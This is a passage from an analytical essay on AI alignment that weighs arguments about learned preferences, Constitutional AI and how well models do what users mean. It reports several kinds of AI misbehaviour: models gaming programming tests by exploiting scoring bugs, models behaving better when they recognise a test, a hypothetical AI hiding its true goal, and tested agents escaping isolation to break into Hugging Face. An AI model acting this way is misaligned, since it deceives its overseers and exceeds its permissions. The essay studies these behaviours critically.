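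Two people thought this was a bad analogy because a stranger is less intelligent than the superintelligence she is supposed to guide, knows nothing about the decision and answers far too slowly. A language model could be part of the machine, with access to the same knowledge and train of thought. One of them compared this to phoning someone who is as clever as the caller and whose brain is plugged into the caller's own. These are advantages, but they don't explain what would make the machine act on the advice. A judge that can easily answer millions of questions also has a drawback, because the machine can search the judge's answers for mistakes, which it could hardly do with a stranger on the phone.

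Someone defending MIRI's position explained why preferences might be harder to train than beliefs. A machine that reasons poorly about chemistry will probably do badly at other subjects too, so many kinds of training push it towards accurate beliefs. But a machine can be an excellent chemist without caring about people. A critic who writes as 1a3orn answered that developers decide what to penalize, so if half of their training examples reward decent behaviour, they penalize bad preferences as much as false beliefs.

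The defender then imagined developers who train an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. The AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but it works out that making diamonds is the best way to satisfy its trainers. It earns the same rewards as an AI that wants diamonds, so training doesn't favour one over the other. 1a3orn was right that training can correct any preference that shows up in behaviour during training, and the defender was right that some preferences might not show up. The CoinRun agents had the same kind of hidden flaw, though they weren't scheming to hide it.

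Understanding people also makes bad goals easier to specify, which is a further argument against Barnett. Suppose a learner prefers short descriptions, so that each extra bit makes a goal half as likely. A system that knows little about people might need 1,000 bits for "do what people value" and 990 for "get people's approval". A system that knows a lot might need only 30 and 20. The gap is 10 bits in both cases, so approval is still 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and the true gap could favour either goal. The example shows only that the gap matters and that good understanding alone doesn't reduce it.

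One participant asked Yudkowsky's side how they knew that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and what it would mean for that claim to be true or false. A commenter called Max H replied that "just a predictor" is only a reminder that the model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, and that programmers decide how to use those probabilities. He doubted that current models had preferences in any proper sense, but he didn't claim to know how they worked inside.

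Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought it better to grant that current language models do care about people's preferences. He saw the problem as making powerful AIs care robustly. They would need to have no conflicting concerns, apply those preferences correctly in new situations, and continue to do so under far more optimization. He said he would change his mind if developers could make a model whose safeguards no prompt could bypass, without relying on separate filters.

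The challenge is a good one as long as a model does what it predicts people would want, because its behaviour then fits both descriptions. But a model sometimes does something else even when it can describe what its user wants. Experimenters can observe this without a theory of what wanting is.

### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, is a well-known way to make a model's behaviour depend on concepts it already has. It has two stages:

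1. The model answers requests meant to provoke harmful replies, criticizes its answers in the light of a written principle, and revises them. The developers then train it on the revised answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the one that fits a written principle better. The developers use these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

A principle can be as short as an instruction to choose the more honest answer. It doesn't have to define honesty, because the model learned a concept of honesty from its earlier training on text, and the word "honest" refers to that concept. The designer in the 2008 argument had only labelled photographs to convey the concept she meant.

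Zack Davis had cited the success of such methods as evidence that training isn't close to arbitrary. He attributed much of that success to their reliance on human text. If developers can train a network to imitate examples of good behaviour, they don't need to understand the structure of human values, and they don't risk leaving out a value like boredom. But Davis expected this protection to weaken as AI systems gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning and fewer from human text. Developers would then be more likely to specify a reward wrongly, and he thought such a mistake could eventually be fatal.

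Later work has tested whether written principles affect behaviour outside the situations used in training. In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training models to read and reason about a short text that forbids deception and covert action. In tests that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this made them behave better. The reduction may therefore be smaller when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

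In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It gives reasons for most of its guidance and reserves absolute rules for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Reasons could help with the borderline cases in premise 4, since a model may be able to apply a reason to a case that no rule mentions. But publishing the text doesn't show whether the model applies the reason as the developers would.

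Carlsmith finds it notable that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He also complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count. Developers can clearly make a model's behaviour in ordinary use depend considerably on human concepts.

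### Doing what people mean

Ordinary requests leave nearly everything unsaid. A person who asks a friend for coffee doesn't expect a bag of raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), argue that the major benchmarks measure what an AI can do but not whether it does what the user means. They propose a way to measure this for AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and payment systems to carry out tasks.

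The proposed test would cover two kinds of failure. An agent might buy a coffee plantation, which suggests that it misread the request. Or it might get the user exactly what she wanted by unacceptable means, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. In that case, it may have understood her but not acted on that understanding. The essay recommends scoring the two failures separately, which would help to distinguish a missing concept from one that has too little influence on the agent's behaviour.

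Schneier and Raghavan describe tests in which some tasks would include a tempting misreading or a forbidden shortcut, and some would be impossible to complete honestly. The testers could also give an agent the same request in several settings where the reasonable response differs. Human judges would decide what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. More harmful failures would count for more. The tests would also measure whether the agent does its job, since it could otherwise get a perfect score by asking endless questions.

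This design is sensible, but it is still a proposal without results. They mention existing tests of narrower problems, including one in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. They also give an anecdote about the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but it also opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. A reasonable person might be annoyed or delighted by this, which suggests that scoring would be hard.

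One reader doubted that such tests would be safe, because they have to give agents real opportunities to misbehave. He pointed to OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the agents' hacking ability.

### Cheating that models can recognize

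Tests of technical skill provide the clearest evidence that models sometimes know what people want and do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that tried to get impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks. They exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task setup instead of solving the problem.

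Confusing instructions don't seem to explain this. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to check that the instructions were clear. The models also showed that they were aware of going against the users' intentions, and they rejected cheating strategies when asked about them. OpenAI's o3 often cheated in similar tests even when instructed not to.

A model's answers about cheating are outputs too, and it may produce them with different internal processes from the ones it uses to work on a task. That would explain how its answers can differ from its behavior, but it wouldn't help the user, who needs the model's concept of what she wants to influence its work during the task.

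The problem persisted a year later, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The evaluation was meant to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, which is over 23 times as long and beyond the range where the test is reliable.

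These findings fit what Davis expected from heavier use of reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for passing automatic tests can learn to pass them by any available means, just as Hibbard's machine could learn to produce smiles by any available means. The findings also limit Barnett's claim that language models do what people intend. In a later exchange he repeated the claim and stressed that the models carry out people's intentions and don't merely understand them. This is true of most everyday requests, but less reliable for long technical tasks with an automatic score, where whatever raises the score may conflict with the model's concept of what the user wants.

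Carlsmith observes that when current models misbehave, they mostly do it for reasons people can recognize, such as completing the task they were given. The cheating doesn't show that the models have long-term plans of their own. Carlsmith had not yet seen especially worrying cases of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he thought this could change fast.

### When a machine searches for the best outcome

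Barnett's human value function would face a much harder test if developers connected it to a machine that maximizes its output. The function might agree with ordinary people about nearly every outcome they can describe and still make rare, large mistakes, and a powerful search would find those mistakes. Most of the direct evidence on heavy optimization is unfavourable, but there is little of it. The reward-model experiments, in which such optimization eventually made answers worse, are small, and no one has tested a current model as the sole guide for a superhuman planner.

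In Barnett's later exchange, a respondent quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to show that good behaviour from weak systems was no surprise. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by pleasing him in roughly the intended way. Once it is intelligent enough, it puts electrodes into his brain. This AI never has to pretend, so we can't rule out the scenario by observing that today's models aren't pretending.

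Barnett replied that language models weren't behaving like the AIs in such stories. They let people shut them down and didn't pursue long-term goals unless trained to. The respondent answered that the models were hardly agents at all, and that the old warnings were about systems that pursue goals over long periods. Still, he agreed it was good news for alignment research that AI had gained general knowledge before this kind of agency. Barnett predicted that within a few years models would act much more independently and remain about as easy to correct. The cheating is some evidence against this prediction but doesn't refute it, because gaming a test is different from resisting correction.

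Barnett and colleagues made the behavioural case more strongly in 2025. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that were not in the training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting against humanity. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discount the models' friendly behaviour because developers trained them to seem friendly and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same objection applies to anyone who acts friendly. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They think a theory can't be tested if it discounts all current behaviour and makes predictions only about superintelligence.

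The demand for testable predictions is reasonable. The cookie analogy is weaker, because people have long experience with colleagues, who are much like them and can't poison the whole human race. A reader also objected that an argument about future systems can be sound before those systems exist. For example, Bostrom's electrode story implies that some flaws will be invisible until a system has new options, and we can examine that reasoning now.

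Barnett and colleagues also dismiss the strange behaviour that hostile prompts produce in current models, because they see no reason why a superintelligence would face inputs chosen to make it fail. But the machine's own search for high scores can turn up such inputs without anyone choosing them. Their better argument is that developers can find and fix faults as AI gradually becomes more powerful. They say that AIs will spend a long period being like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that language models have already become much easier to control from one version to the next. This argument is also the best answer to premise 5, as long as the faults appear while people can still correct them.

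Carlsmith accepts more of the pessimists' case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term values are disastrous under extreme optimization, and he thinks AIs built with current methods will probably have motives strange enough to be disastrous under those conditions. But he argues that developers should be trying to build an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities for what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one that could safely run the world on its own values.

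This goal leaves much more room for error. The machine has to refuse harmful actions in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but its concepts don't have to match human ones everywhere, and its idea of a good future doesn't have to be perfect. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be useful for sorting pictures of cats even though adversarial examples can fool it. A machine like this could have an odd concept of happiness and do no damage, because it wouldn't be trying to fill the galaxy with happiness.

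But a refusal also depends on learned concepts. A machine with any long-term goals may look for a plan that its concept of a forbidden action fails to cover. Strange motives would make it harder for people to predict where those gaps are, and the refusals have to work the first time that failure would be catastrophic. The cheating models are a mild warning, because they took a route they could themselves identify as forbidden. Carlsmith thinks that AIs about as reliable as today's could do a great deal of useful work on alignment, especially if developers get better at dealing with problems like cheating. Yet he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than people, with strange motives, to turn down chances to gain power. If developers have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.
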